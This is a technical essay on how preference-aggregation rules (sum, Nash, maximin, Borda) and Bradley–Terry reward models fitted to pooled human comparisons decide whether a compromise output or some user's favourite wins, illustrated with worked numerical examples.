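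If we rescale each user's utility so that their best output scores 1 and their worst scores 0, the middle output scores c = 1 − 2⁻ᵖ. For p = 2, c is 0.75, the same rating Ana and Ben give the medium answer on compound interest. For p = 0.5, c is 0.29, close to the 0.3 Ana gives the medium answer on tenancy law, where an answer that only partly fits is of little use.

Formal models often assume utility curves that favour compromise or are neutral towards it. *The Politics of Personalized News Aggregation* (2019), a model of voters and candidates, assumes that voters' utilities are concave, meaning that each further step from the ideal point lowers utility by at least as much as the last. It gives minus the distance and minus the squared distance as standard examples, which correspond to p = 1 and p = 2. This assumption excludes the case where p is below 1.

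Research on where to put shops and depots provides a contrast. In *When Is Heterogeneous Distance-Decay Facility Location Tractable?* (He, Cheng and Dong, 2026), the outputs are sites on a map and the users are places that need serving. The paper's retail data fit an exponential curve that is steepest near the customer. A site's value to a customer at distance r is e^(−r/R), with R about 1.4 km.

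Suppose two equally weighted customers are a distance D apart, and a shop's value to each decays exponentially with distance. A shop at the midpoint is worth x = e^(−D/2R) to each customer, for a total of 2x. A shop next to either customer has a total of 1 + x². This is higher by (1 − x)², which is positive whatever the distance between them, so the midpoint always has a lower total than a site that is one customer's favourite. This result is about shops, not answers to questions, but it is a reason not to assume that people's utility is always concave.

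A floor on utility can have a similar effect. He and colleagues single out coverage rules that fall linearly to zero and then stay there. Suppose an output at distance r is worth 1 − r/8 to each of the users at 0 and 10, or zero beyond a distance of 8. The midpoint is worth 0.375 to each, for a total of 0.75, while either end has a total of 1. Once an output is useless to someone, moving it farther away does not lower that person's utility, so maximising the total no longer favours an output useful to both users.

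#### Outputs that vary continuously

If the assistant can choose any point between 0 and 10, and p is 2, the optimum is the weighted mean of the ideal points, which is 10(1 − λ) when the user at 0 has weight λ. Equal weights put it at 5. A weight of 0.99 puts it at 0.1, which is still not the favourite of the user at 0. If the only possible outputs are 0, 5 and 10, that user gets their favourite once λ exceeds 0.75.

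This happens because a smooth curve is flat at its peak. Moving from 0 to 0.1 lowers the utility of the user at 0 by 0.01 and raises that of the user at 10 by almost 2. Even a user with a very small weight can therefore move the optimum away from someone else's peak. When all the utilities are smooth and concave, a user's favourite can be the optimum only if the other users' weighted slopes sum to zero there. They do for three equally weighted users with ideal points 0, 5 and 10, but if the middle user moves to 2, the optimum shifts to 4, which is no user's ideal point. On a continuum, then, the optimum is usually nobody's favourite, but the resulting loss can be small. In the example with a weight of 0.99, the heavier user loses 0.01, compared with a loss of 100 at the far end.

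*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that maximising a weighted sum picks the point on the Pareto frontier where the frontier's slope matches the weights. At the ideal point of the user at 0, a small move hardly changes that user's utility but changes the other's quickly, and no ratio of positive weights matches such a slope. Each user's favourite is Pareto-optimal here, yet no positive weights select it. A theorem of Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell, which Che and colleagues cite, guarantees only that positive weights can select points arbitrarily close to it. This problem doesn't arise with a finite list of outputs, because every output that no lottery dominates maximises the sum for some positive weights.

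When p is 1, a user's loss has a sharp corner at the ideal point and grows at its full rate from the first step away. The optimum on a line is then the weighted median of the ideal points, which is always some user's favourite, though it can tie with points in between. For ideal points 0, 2 and 10, the median is 2, with a total loss of 10, while the mean of 4 has a total loss of 12. When p is below 1, the total loss is concave between any two neighbouring ideal points, so it is lowest at one of those ideal points. On a line, p = 1 is therefore the dividing point for any number of users.

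In two dimensions, the dividing point can be lower than p = 1. Suppose users care about both length and technical level, and three of them have ideal points at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1. The centre is about 0.58 from each corner. At p = 1, the total loss is 1.73 at the centre and 2 at any corner. The corners have a lower total loss than the centre only when p is below about 0.74. Three users whose ideals lie in different directions leave more room for a compromise than two with opposing ideals, just as c had to exceed only one third when there were three users.

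He and colleagues prove that the summed value of a site is concave exactly when the value to each customer is concave in distance. A concave total has no local peaks below its maximum, so a search that keeps moving uphill will find the maximum. With curves such as p = 0.5, the total can have a separate local peak at each user's ideal point, and a system that improves its output step by step can get stuck at the ideal point of a user with little weight. The system would then have failed to maximise the sum, since another output has a higher total.

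### How many users and how many outputs

The numbers of users and outputs matter as well, and a simple random model shows how. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, analyse voting rules on the assumption that each user's utility for each output is a separate draw from the same distribution. Users then have nothing systematic in common, and no output is better than another in advance. If ties have no chance of occurring, each of the m outputs is equally likely to be a given user's favourite. The probability that a particular output is the favourite of none of n users is

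(1 − 1/m)ⁿ,

a count that *Multidimensional Bayesian Utility Maximization* (2024) uses for bidders and items.

With 10 outputs, this probability is 59% for 5 users, 12% for 20 and less than 0.003% for 100. The chance that at least one of the ten outputs has no supporter is at most ten times as large, so with 100 users it is below 0.03%, and the optimum is almost certain to be somebody's favourite. In general, with n users and m outputs, the average number of outputs without a supporter is at most m × e^(−n/m), which becomes tiny once n is several times m ln m. Caragiannis and Fehrs prove one of their results for at least 6m ln m users, which is 139 users for 10 outputs. With that many users, the average is at most 1/m⁵, or one in a hundred thousand for 10 outputs.

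Even if the output with the best total is one user's favourite, most of the 100 users would still prefer a different one. The result also depends on users' preferences being independent. In the restaurant example, both partners rank the English restaurant second, and adding a thousand couples with the same two rankings would not make it anyone's favourite. One additional person who likes it best would make it a favourite while barely changing the totals.

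The opposite limit has few users and many outputs. Two users have at most two favourites between them, however many outputs there are. Ana's favourite out of ten million is close to the best possible for her, but its value to Ben is a random draw because their tastes are independent. With so many outputs, some will be close to the best possible for both.

Suppose the utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. About mt²/2 of the m outputs have a total within t of the maximum possible, 2, so the best total typically falls short of 2 by an amount proportional to 1/√m. Ana's favourite can have the best total only if Ben's utility for it is within about that distance of 1, and the probability of this is also proportional to 1/√m. The same is true of Ben's favourite, so the probability that the output with the best total is either user's favourite is roughly 2.5/√m, or about 25% with 100 outputs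 and 2.5% with 10,000.

The same reasoning works for any fixed number of users with bounded utilities, provided that utilities can come arbitrarily close to the upper limit but have zero probability of reaching it. As the list of outputs grows, the output with the best total approaches the limit for every user, while one user's favourite is still just a random draw for the others. Normally distributed utilities have no upper limit, but a compromise still has a better total than any user's favourite. With enough outputs, the compromise exceeds each user's average utility by about 1/√n as much as that user's favourite does, where n is the number of users. This ratio is 71% for two users and 50% for four.

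As users are added, the number of Pareto-optimal outputs grows much faster than the number of favourites. *Can we reach Pareto optimal outcomes using bottom-up approaches?* (2016) reports a formula by O'Neill for the expected number of Pareto-optimal outcomes when all preference rankings are equally likely. For 100 outputs, it gives about 5 with two users, 14 with three and 44 with five, of which at most 2, 3 and 5 respectively can be favourites. The aggregate optimum always comes from the Pareto-optimal set, though some outputs in that set may never maximise the aggregate because lotteries over other outputs dominate them.

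The argument fails for some distributions, however long the list is. A distribution is heavy-tailed when its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decline. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when the errors in a learned reward have this property. They start from the standard fact that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed values is large, the most likely cause is one extreme value rather than two fairly large ones. If Ana's and Ben's utilities are independent and heavy-tailed, the output with the highest total is therefore most likely one that either Ana or Ben values enormously, and so is that person's favourite.

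If every output is worth either 1 or 0 to each user, the output with the highest total is always among some user's favourites. If its total is positive, it is worth 1 to at least one user, and no output can be worth more to them. If its total is zero, every user is indifferent between all the outputs. Caragiannis and Fehrs use an extreme case of such utilities, in which each user values each output at 1 with probability 1/(nm). The table of utilities then contains a single 1 on average, so one user's liking for one output often decides the winner.

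Which limit better describes an AI model depends on what counts as an output. A company choosing among three default answer lengths for millions of people has few outputs, and each length will surely be someone's favourite. But *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model by its effect on people's welfare across all the decisions it will make. Each decision in that framework is between two actions, so the action with the higher total is always somebody's favourite, but the model as a whole may be no one's.

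Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about ten decisions, and each is equally likely to be the one who cares more about any given decision, independently of the others. Maximising the equally weighted sum of their utilities settles each decision in favour of whoever cares more about it. The resulting model is ideal for one of them only if that person cares more about all ten decisions. The chance that either Ana or Ben does is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.2%.

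Adding users brings the optimum closer to being someone's favourite only if their tastes differ from those already represented. If a million users fall into three groups, and everyone within a group has the same tastes, they have only three favourites between them and count as three users in this calculation.

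## How scales, weights and the choice of welfare function change the winner

In every total so far, a point of one user's utility counts the same as a point of another's. C has the highest total, 1.2, for the two users whose utilities for A, C and B are (1, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 1). Tripling the first user's numbers to (3, 1.8, 0) would change none of that user's choices, because the user still ranks the outputs in the same order and still finds C exactly as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B. But the totals become 3 for A, 2.4 for C and 1 for B, so the change of units alone replaces a winner that was neither user's favourite with A, the first user's favourite.

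Tripling a user's numbers has the same effect as tripling that user's weight. If we multiply the first user's numbers by k, C wins only while k is between (1 − c)/c and c/(1 − c). That range is 0.67 to 1.5 when c is 0.6, and 0.11 to 9 when c is 0.9. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until the units are fixed. Adding a constant to one user's numbers, however, doesn't change which option has the highest sum.

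### Putting users on a common scale

A common remedy is *range normalisation*, which returns every user to the 0-to-1 scale already used for A, C and B. This undoes the tripling and gives everyone the same maximum influence, because switching outputs can change each user's contribution to the total by at most one point, and nobody gains influence by reporting larger numbers.

Scaling each user's utilities to run from 0 to 1 assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone. The gap becomes 1 both for a user choosing between two shades of blue and for one choosing between a safe and a dangerous dose of a drug. Börgers and Postl, who use this scale in their example of a couple choosing a restaurant, note that changing a person's range would amount to changing that person's weight.

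Range normalisation also makes the result depend on outputs that nobody would choose. Suppose the example with c = 0.6 also includes an output D, which the first user rates 0.5 and the second finds appalling and rates −1. The second user's range is now 2 points instead of 1, so rescaling turns that user's utilities for A, C, B and D into 0.5, 0.8, 1 and 0. The totals are 1.5 for A, 1.4 for C, 1 for B and 0.5 for D. A now beats C because adding D halved the differences between the second user's utilities for A, B and C.

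Two utility scales can cover the same options and the same range but differ in shape. In *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, Echenique and Núñez (2026) imagine the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus choosing a policy x between 0 and 1. Caesar's utility is 1 − x and Bibulus's is √x, so both run from 0 to 1. The sum is highest at x = 0.25, which is neither consul's favourite. If Bibulus's utility were x instead, he would rank the policies the same way, but the sum would be 1 for every policy.

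Echenique and Núñez propose measuring a policy's worth to someone by the share of all possible policies that are no better for that person. This extends the idea behind Borda points to infinitely many options, and it turns Bibulus's √x into x. The method still requires choosing how to measure the size of a set of policies. They prove that a suitable measure can justify any Pareto-optimal policy that is neither person's favourite, so the choice of measure leaves about as much freedom as the choice of weights.

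### Arrow's theorem

Someone who doubts that utilities are comparable at all might prefer to use only rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked what a rule could do with that information. The rule sees the order in which each user ranks the outputs and nothing about how much they care. Arrow wanted it to meet five conditions:

- It works for every combination of rankings that users might have.
- It produces a group ranking without cycles.
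- If every user prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each user ranks X against Y.
- No single user's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three outputs and a finite number of users greater than one. Borda breaks only the fourth, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In the earlier example, with rankings A, C, D, B and B, C, D, A, C leads A by four points to three. If both users move D to last place, A and C tie on four points, although neither user has changed how they rank A against C.

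*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorem to RLHF by treating labelers as voters who rank a model's outputs. In one example, 30% of labelers rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 wins a plurality vote. If output 3 is eliminated for having the fewest first places, output 1 wins the runoff with 55%. (The paper's text swaps these two winners.) Majority votes between pairs of outputs produce a cycle, in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1.

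Each of the three outputs is some group's favourite, so at least one group gets its first choice whichever output wins. Arrow's difficulty still arises, because his theorem concerns how a rule behaves across all possible rankings, not whether a particular winner is anyone's favourite. Plurality voting always selects somebody's favourite but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. A dictatorship always selects the dictator's favourite and meets every condition except non-dictatorship.

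The theorem also does not apply to a sum of utilities on a fixed common scale, which uses more information than Arrow allows. Such a sum meets versions of all five conditions. It meets independence because the totals for A and C depend only on what users get from A and C. A sum of range-normalised utilities does not meet independence, as adding D showed.

Mishra recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use and build models for particular groups instead of everyone. Publishing the rule is reasonable, since the labelers' rankings alone don't determine a winner. The paper also concludes that any AI trained with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension", but neither Arrow's theorem nor the second theorem Mishra uses supports this.

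That second theorem, by the economist Amartya Sen, concerns personal rights. Suppose at least two people each have a pair of options over which their own preference must prevail. Sen proved that no rule can guarantee this for all possible preferences and also never choose an option when everyone prefers another. Mishra illustrates the theorem with two labelers and three statements about a political party, but the example produces no conflict. The first labeler ranks the statements 3, 1, 2 and the second ranks them 2, 3, 1. The first labeler's right over statements 1 and 3 rules out 1, and the second's right over 2 and 3 rules out 3, which leaves 2, the second labeler's favourite. If the second labeler's ranking were 1, 2, 3, statement 2 would still be the only one left, but both labelers would prefer statement 1. So the conflict depends on what people want, and a model need not be misaligned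 with users who agree with one another.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the Sen–Weymark objection

Harsanyi presented a theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* sets it out with three premises. The first two are that each user's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory and that the group's ranking does too. The third, a Pareto condition, is that a lottery at least as good for every user is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for at least one user.

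These premises imply a weighted sum. If two lotteries give every user the same expected utility, the Pareto condition makes them equally good overall, so a lottery's overall value depends only on the users' expected utilities. A half-and-half mixture of two lotteries gives each user the midpoint of their two expected utilities. The mixture's overall value is also the midpoint of the two lotteries' overall values, because the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory too. The same reasoning applies to other proportions. Only a weighted sum, plus a constant, behaves this way, and the Pareto condition makes every weight positive.

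The theorem does not fix the weights, so it cannot determine whether C or a favourite should win when c is 0.6. Greaves writes the conclusion as an unweighted sum, but only for suitably chosen utility scales, so the choice of units still sets the weights. Requiring symmetry between users determines the winner only if their units are comparable.

Another objection, from Sen and the economist John Weymark, is that the utilities in the theorem describe how people choose between lotteries, while utilitarians want to add up well-being, which may be something else. Suppose C is as good to each user as a 60% chance of their favourite, but only because they dislike risk, and it gives them 36% of the well-being their favourite would. C then has a total utility of 1.2 and a total well-being of 0.72, while A and B each total 1 on both measures. Harsanyi's sum therefore selects C, while a sum of well-being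 selects A or B.

Greaves replies that there was no precise quantity of well-being for Harsanyi to get wrong. On her view, early utilitarians such as Bentham and Mill used the word "well-being" without settling whether one improvement was twice as large as another, Harsanyi used lotteries to make the idea precise, and the dispute is about what the word means. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, grants that another defence, from John Broome and Mathias Risse, draws on a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but does not accept that it settles the normative question. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, still call Harsanyi's arguments for summing compelling. Even if Greaves is right about what "well-being" means, anyone choosing an output has to decide whether C counts as 0.6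 or 0.36, and the winner depends on that decision.

### Sum, product and maximin

The *Nash* rule, which comes from John Nash's work on bargaining, multiplies users' utilities instead of adding them. *Maximin* scores an output by the utility of whoever gets least from it. Neither fits Harsanyi's premises. Under maximin, for example, A and B each score 0 because each leaves one user with nothing. If the group obeys expected utility theory, a coin toss between them must also score 0. The group would then prefer an output worth 0.01 to each user, although each user's expected utility from the coin toss is 0.5.

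The table shows the winner and its score under each rule. The first four rows use A, C and B. The second and third rows start from the c = 0.6 case and change only the first user's numbers.

| Case | Sum | Product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.6 | C (1.2) | C (0.36) | C (0.6) |
| First user's numbers tripled | A (3) | C (1.08) | C (0.6) |
| 1 added to first user's numbers | C (2.2) | B (1) | B (1) |
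| c = 0.4 | A and B tie (1) | C (0.16) | C (0.4) |
| Tenancy law | Short (11) | Short (10) | Medium (3) |
| Compound interest, with Carla | Medium (17) | Medium (64) | Short (2) |

Tripling one user's numbers triples every product and leaves the winner unchanged, so the Nash rule needs no common unit. It does need a meaningful zero for each user, such as the value of getting no answer, because adding 1 to the first user's numbers changes the winner from C to B. A sum needs comparable units but no meaningful zero. Maximin needs both because it compares how well off different people are.

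Other rules raise each utility to a power p before adding. (The earlier p applied to distances, not utilities.) When p is below 1, an extra point of utility counts for more if the user has little. A and B each score 1 and C scores 2cᵖ, so C wins when c is greater than 2 to the power −1/p. This threshold is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.5 when p is 1, and about 0.71 when p is 2. As p approaches zero, so does the threshold, and the ranking approaches that of the Nash rule.

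Greater concern for the worse off therefore makes it easier for this kind of compromise to win, but not every kind, as the last row of the table shows. Carla gets 2 from the short answer and 1 from either of the others, so maximin selects the short answer, which is both Ana's and Carla's favourite. This raises Carla's utility by one point and lowers Ben's from 8 to 2.

### Which rules comparison data can support

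Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose a family of rules for combining separate reward models, one for each labeler. An output's score is

(1/α) × log(average of exp(αuᵢ)).

When α is 0, the ordinary average replaces the formula. The score approaches the lowest utility as α falls towards minus infinity, and the highest as α rises towards infinity. Among A, C and B, the compromise wins when c exceeds about 0.14 at α = −5, 0.38 at α = −1, 0.5 at α = 0 and 0.62 at α = 1.

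Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms. Scores should rise when utilities rise, treat users alike and change continuously. Users who are indifferent between two outputs should not affect how those outputs compare. Adding the same constant to everyone's utilities should not change the choice. The last axiom, the Pigou–Dalton principle, favours transfers from better-off to worse-off users. The paper presents all six axioms as holding for the whole family, but a positive α violates the Pigou–Dalton principle because such a transfer then lowers the score.

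The axiom about constants covers only adding the same constant to everyone's scores, but comparison data can't rule out a different constant for each user. Bradley–Terry choices depend only on score differences, so the data fit equally well if we add 1 to the first user's scores but not the second's. With α = −1 and c = 0.6, that addition changes the winner from C to B, which then leads 1.00 to 0.98.

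Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) generalise this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They require an aggregate to rank outputs the same way for every set of user rewards that fits the comparisons. Since each user's reward includes an arbitrary constant, the ranking of two outputs can depend only on how much each user's reward differs between them. If the outputs cover a wide enough range of rewards and the aggregate is continuous or monotonic, it must be affine (a weighted sum plus a constant). Strictly, any increasing function of such a sum also qualifies, because it gives the same ranking. Shirali and colleagues conclude that this rules out maximin and the Nash rule, and they favour the plain average because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

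The result solves the problem of each user's zero but assumes a common unit. The same curve must link scores to choices for everyone, so that a two-point lead means the same chance of being chosen for every user. Someone who chooses consistently then appears to have stronger preferences than someone who chooses less consistently, even if they care equally. Without that assumption, we could stretch each user's scores as well as shift them. The winner under any sum that gives weight to two opposed users would then depend on how we stretched their scores, as the tripling example showed. Only a sum that counts a single user would avoid this, and that user would be a dictator in Arrow's sense.

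Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, recommend one of the rules that this result excludes. They sort labelers into groups, learn a reward model for each group, and train the language model to maximise the reward of whichever group does worst. They do this because training on a single reward can neglect what a minority wants. In their film-review experiment, a majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text, and the single-reward model wrote positive text and ignored conciseness.

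They also prove a lower bound on how far a model trained on a single reward falls short of the best model for a particular group. The bound is larger for smaller groups and for groups with more distinctive preferences. Pooling therefore causes a loss, but the result doesn't show that maximin avoids it. A maximin model also gives everyone the same policy, so it too will usually fall short of what is best for each group.

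The two papers conflict because maximin requires identifying the worst-off group, which can't be done from comparisons within groups. Adding 1 to every reward in one group's model fits that group's choices just as well and may make another group the worst off. A developer can settle the question by choosing a baseline, for example by measuring each group's gain over the original model's answers. Park and colleagues mention a similar fix for the Nash rule, which is to subtract each user's lowest reward before multiplying. Shirali and colleagues' result doesn't exclude such rules, because these rules score an output partly by what users think of other outputs. Maximin therefore remains possible, but the comparisons don't determine the baseline, and changing the baseline or including a terrible option like D can change the winner.

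### Getting people to reveal how much they care

If comparisons don't reveal intensities, a developer could ask for them directly, but people may have reason to misreport them. Suppose the couple from the restaurant example pick the compromise when their reported values for it add up to more than 1, and otherwise toss a coin between their favourites. One partner values the compromise at 0.8 and the other at 0.3. If both are honest, they get the compromise, which is worth 0.3 to the second partner. If the second partner reports 0.1 instead, they toss the coin, which is worth 0.5 to that partner. A partner who values the compromise at more than 0.5 has an incentive to overstate it.

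Börgers and Postl show that no rule can always maximise the weighted sum and also make honesty worthwhile. When the weights are unequal, a rule that maximises the sum never selects the favourite of the partner with less weight. That partner can only get the compromise or their worst option, so they always claim to love the compromise. With equal weights, a rule can discourage such exaggeration by giving partners who claim to like the compromise more a lower chance of their own favourite. But when the values t₁ and t₂ add up to less than 1, the natural scheme of this kind would have to select the two favourites with probabilities 1 − t₂ and 1 − t₁, which add up to more than 1. Börgers and Postl show that every other scheme would also need probabilities that add up to more than 1 on average.

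In their model, the best honest rule lost at most 0.025% of the achievable welfare across the 100 distributions of values they tested, with equal weights. When all values are equally likely, this rule differs from the ideal one mainly because it rules out the compromise if either partner values it below about 0.08. However, the model is favourable to honesty in other ways, because it has only two people, each knows the other's ranking, and the distribution of values is common knowledge.

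Park and colleagues show that one labeler can change the group result by lying when the rule uses only the lowest rating for each answer. In their example, every labeler but one rates the first of two answers 20% and the second 80%. The last labeler's honest ratings are 60% and 40%, which produce a group result of 33% to 67%. By claiming 87% and 13% instead, that labeler moves the group result to exactly 60% to 40%, however many others there are. Park and colleagues propose charging labelers for the harm their reports cause others, which makes honest reporting the best strategy. Börgers and Postl's model excludes such payments.

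The *multimatum*, the procedure in Echenique and Núñez's title, partly solves this problem without using money. Caesar proposes a set of policies. Bibulus either picks one of them or replies with a set at least as large, from which Caesar must pick. Suppose Caesar wants the lowest policy possible and offers every policy from 0 to x. Bibulus can pick x, or reply with an equally large set running from 1 − x to 1, from which Caesar would pick 1 − x. Bibulus therefore picks x only if it is at least 1/2, so Caesar offers the policies from 0 to 1/2 and Bibulus picks 1/2. An arbitrator can enforce these steps without knowing what either consul wants.

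However, the consuls themselves must know each other's preferences, whereas Börgers and Postl's partners have private values. The multimatum also may not reach the highest sum of utilities, because it maximises the lower of the two people's scores, where an outcome's score for a person is the share of options that are no better for them than that outcome. Suppose a couple use it to agree on a lottery over the three restaurants, and value the compromise at 0.95 and 0.1. The sum is highest, at 1.05, if they always choose the compromise. Under the multimatum, they get the compromise about 74% of the time and the second partner's favourite otherwise, for a total of about 1.04. The multimatum also works only for two people, and Echenique and Núñez expect that extending it to many would be difficult.

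## What a reward model learns from pooled comparisons

A single reward model fitted to comparisons from people with different tastes aggregates their preferences and ranks outputs by Borda score rather than average utility. It can therefore favour a compromise that does not maximise average utility, or reject one that does.

### Why the fit ranks outputs by Borda score

Labelers compare pairs of randomly drawn outputs for a single prompt. D(z) is the probability of drawing output z, and P(y, z) is the share of people who prefer y to z. We assume that there are enough comparisons to measure these shares exactly and that the reward model can give each output y any score r(y). Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the Borda result for reward models, and Halpern and colleagues give a shorter proof in three steps.

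The first step concerns one pair. Let d = r(y) − r(z) be y's lead over z, and let σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) be the Bradley–Terry probability that y wins. The average penalty for the pair is

−P(y, z) log σ(d) − (1 − P(y, z)) log(1 − σ(d)).

When d increases slightly, this penalty changes at the rate σ(d) − P(y, z), the predicted share of wins minus the actual share.

The second step takes all of y's pairs together. Raising r(y) increases y's lead over every other output at once. At the best fit, no small change in r(y) can reduce the total penalty, so the gaps between predicted and actual shares must cancel out. Summing over all outputs z,

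Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) P(y, z).

The left-hand side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict for y. The right-hand side is how often people prefer y to a randomly drawn alternative, which is y's Borda score. The fitted scores can mispredict individual pairs, but they must match every output's overall win rate.

For the third step, define f(t) = Σ D(z) σ(t − r(z)) for any number t. This function is the same for every output, and it increases with t because each of its terms does. Since y's Borda score equals f(r(y)), one output has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher learned score.

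The proof doesn't use users' utilities or assume that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If their choices do follow it and everyone has the same utilities, the Borda ranking matches the utility ranking. When tastes vary, the two rankings can differ. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the second step to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments, where a player's rating has to predict how many games that player won.

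An output that wins every comparison would have an infinite score, so Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores and prove that the ranking stays the same. The result also covers direct preference optimisation. Shirali and colleagues show that, with plenty of data, the ratio of an output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model follows the order of the Borda scores. The assumption that every output can have its own score matters more, because a real network computes all scores from shared parameters, and the result can then fail.

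### Inconsistent answers reveal intensity

Return to the two users whose utilities for A, C and B are (1, c, 0) and (0, c, 1). Suppose each user prefers one output to another with probability σ(η × difference in utility), where a larger η means more consistent choices. The share of comparisons in which C beats A is then

½σ(ηc) + ½σ(−η(1 − c)).

This is above one half exactly when c > 1 − c, which means c > 1/2. The same holds for C against B, while A and B split evenly. The compromise C therefore has the highest learned score exactly when c > 1/2, which is also when it has the highest sum of utilities.

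If both users always choose the output they like better, all three outputs tie for any value of c, as Ana's and Ben's drafts did. The table, which uses c = 0.6, shows how information about intensity is gradually lost as choices become more consistent. C's true lead over A in average utility is 0.1. The last column divides the learned lead by η to put it in the same units.

| η | Chance of choosing one's favourite over one's worst | C's share against A | Learned lead of C |
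|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52.3% | 0.094 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 53.6% | 0.029 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 50.8% | 0.003 |
| No noise | 100% | 50% | 0 |

People who sometimes choose against their own preference do so more often when they only slightly prefer one option, so the frequency of their mistakes indicates how strong their preference is. Labelers who always chose the option they preferred would not provide this information.

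The tie depends on the two groups being equal in size. If 55% of users resemble the first user and nobody makes mistakes, A, the majority's favourite, beats both C and B by 55 to 45 and has the highest learned score even when c is 0.9. Maximising the sum would instead select C, which is nobody's favourite but averages 0.9 against 0.55 for A.

Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects remove the noise before fitting the model by replacing conflicting labels for a pair with the majority's choice. The learned scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by the number of pairwise majority contests they win. C's 52.3% share against A in the table's first row would become 100%, just as a 99% share would.

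### A compromise with less total utility than its rivals

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the learned reward favours the middle option too much. Three equally common types of user want a summary, which can be short, medium or long. Each type's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with η = 1, and labelers see all three lengths equally often.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
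| First user | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second user | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third user | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | **1.33** | 1 | **1.33** |
| Borda score | 0.499 | **0.502** | 0.499 |

When medium is compared with short, the first and third users each gain 1 from medium and prefer it 73.1% of the time. The second user loses 3 and prefers it only 4.7% of the time. Averaged across the three users, medium beats short 50.3% of the time, and by symmetry it beats long at the same rate. Short and long split evenly. The Borda scores in the table also count each output's comparison with itself as a half.

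Each gain of 1 raises medium's share 23 points above an even split, for a total of 46 points. The loss of 3 lowers it 45 points below an even split. The loss is three times as large as either gain, but it counts for slightly less than the two gains combined because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as differences grow.

Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion", but medium's lead is tiny. If the reference model wrote the three lengths equally often, and the weight β on the penalty for departing from it were 0.2, training would raise medium's share only from 33% to 35%. If people always chose the length they preferred, they would favour medium over each of the other lengths by two to one, and the same training would raise its share to 94%.

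The third user likes medium best, though only by one point, and the result depends on that mild preference. If the third user had no preference among the three lengths, medium would win only 43% of its comparisons with each rival and come last.

The learned reward can also wrongly select an output that is nobody's favourite, as in the four-output case from the discussion of Borda points. One user's utilities for A, C, D and B were 1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, and the other's for B, C, D and A were the same. The total is 0.8 for C and 1 for each of A and B. When η is 3, the comparisons are noisy enough for A and B to keep their lead in Borda score. When η is 10, C leads by 0.57 to 0.51, because both users now prefer it to D more reliably. Maximising total utility would select A or B, so the choice of C comes from the training procedure alone.

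Siththaranjan and colleagues explain how Borda count differs from average utility. When choices are noise-free and labelers see all outputs equally often, an output's Borda score equals its average percentile across users' rankings, whereas average utility is the mean of the utilities themselves. Percentiles can't exceed 100, so a user who adores an output adds no more to its Borda score than one who slightly prefers it to everything else.

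They also prove that the two rankings agree if, apart from a technical requirement, users' departures from the average rating behave like independent random draws from the same distribution for every output. Roughly, every output has to be equally divisive. This condition fails in the cases of most interest here, where users give the compromise similar ratings but disagree sharply about the alternatives.

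### The choice of comparisons can change the winner

D(z), the probability of drawing an output for comparison, appears in the Borda score but not in average utility. Suppose, in another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, that two equally common types of user have these utilities:

| | First output | Second output | Third output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | **5** | 4 |

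The third output is nobody's favourite and has the lowest average. If labelers draw it 2% of the time and the other two equally often, the second output gets the highest learned score. If they draw it 4% of the time, the first output does, with the switch at about 3.7%. The second output wins only 50.2% of its comparisons with the first, but the first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it 52% of the time. More comparisons with the third output therefore raise the first output's score relative to the second's. Even with infinite data, the top-scoring output would still depend on how often labelers draw the third.

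How consistently labelers choose can also change the winner. When labelers see all three outputs equally often, the first output wins at η = 1, but the second wins at η = 0.5. Noisier choices make the learned ranking match average utility again, because the curve is closer to a straight line over small differences.

Near-copies are a likely source of such shifts in practice. A language model asked for several candidate answers may paraphrase one answer many times, and each paraphrase gives that answer more weight in the other answers' Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to candidates that are close to many others. A developer who uses it still has to decide how to measure the distance between two answers.

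Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Its users vote between answers from two anonymous language models, and the site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the pooled votes. The site shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the ranking depends partly on which models it pairs.

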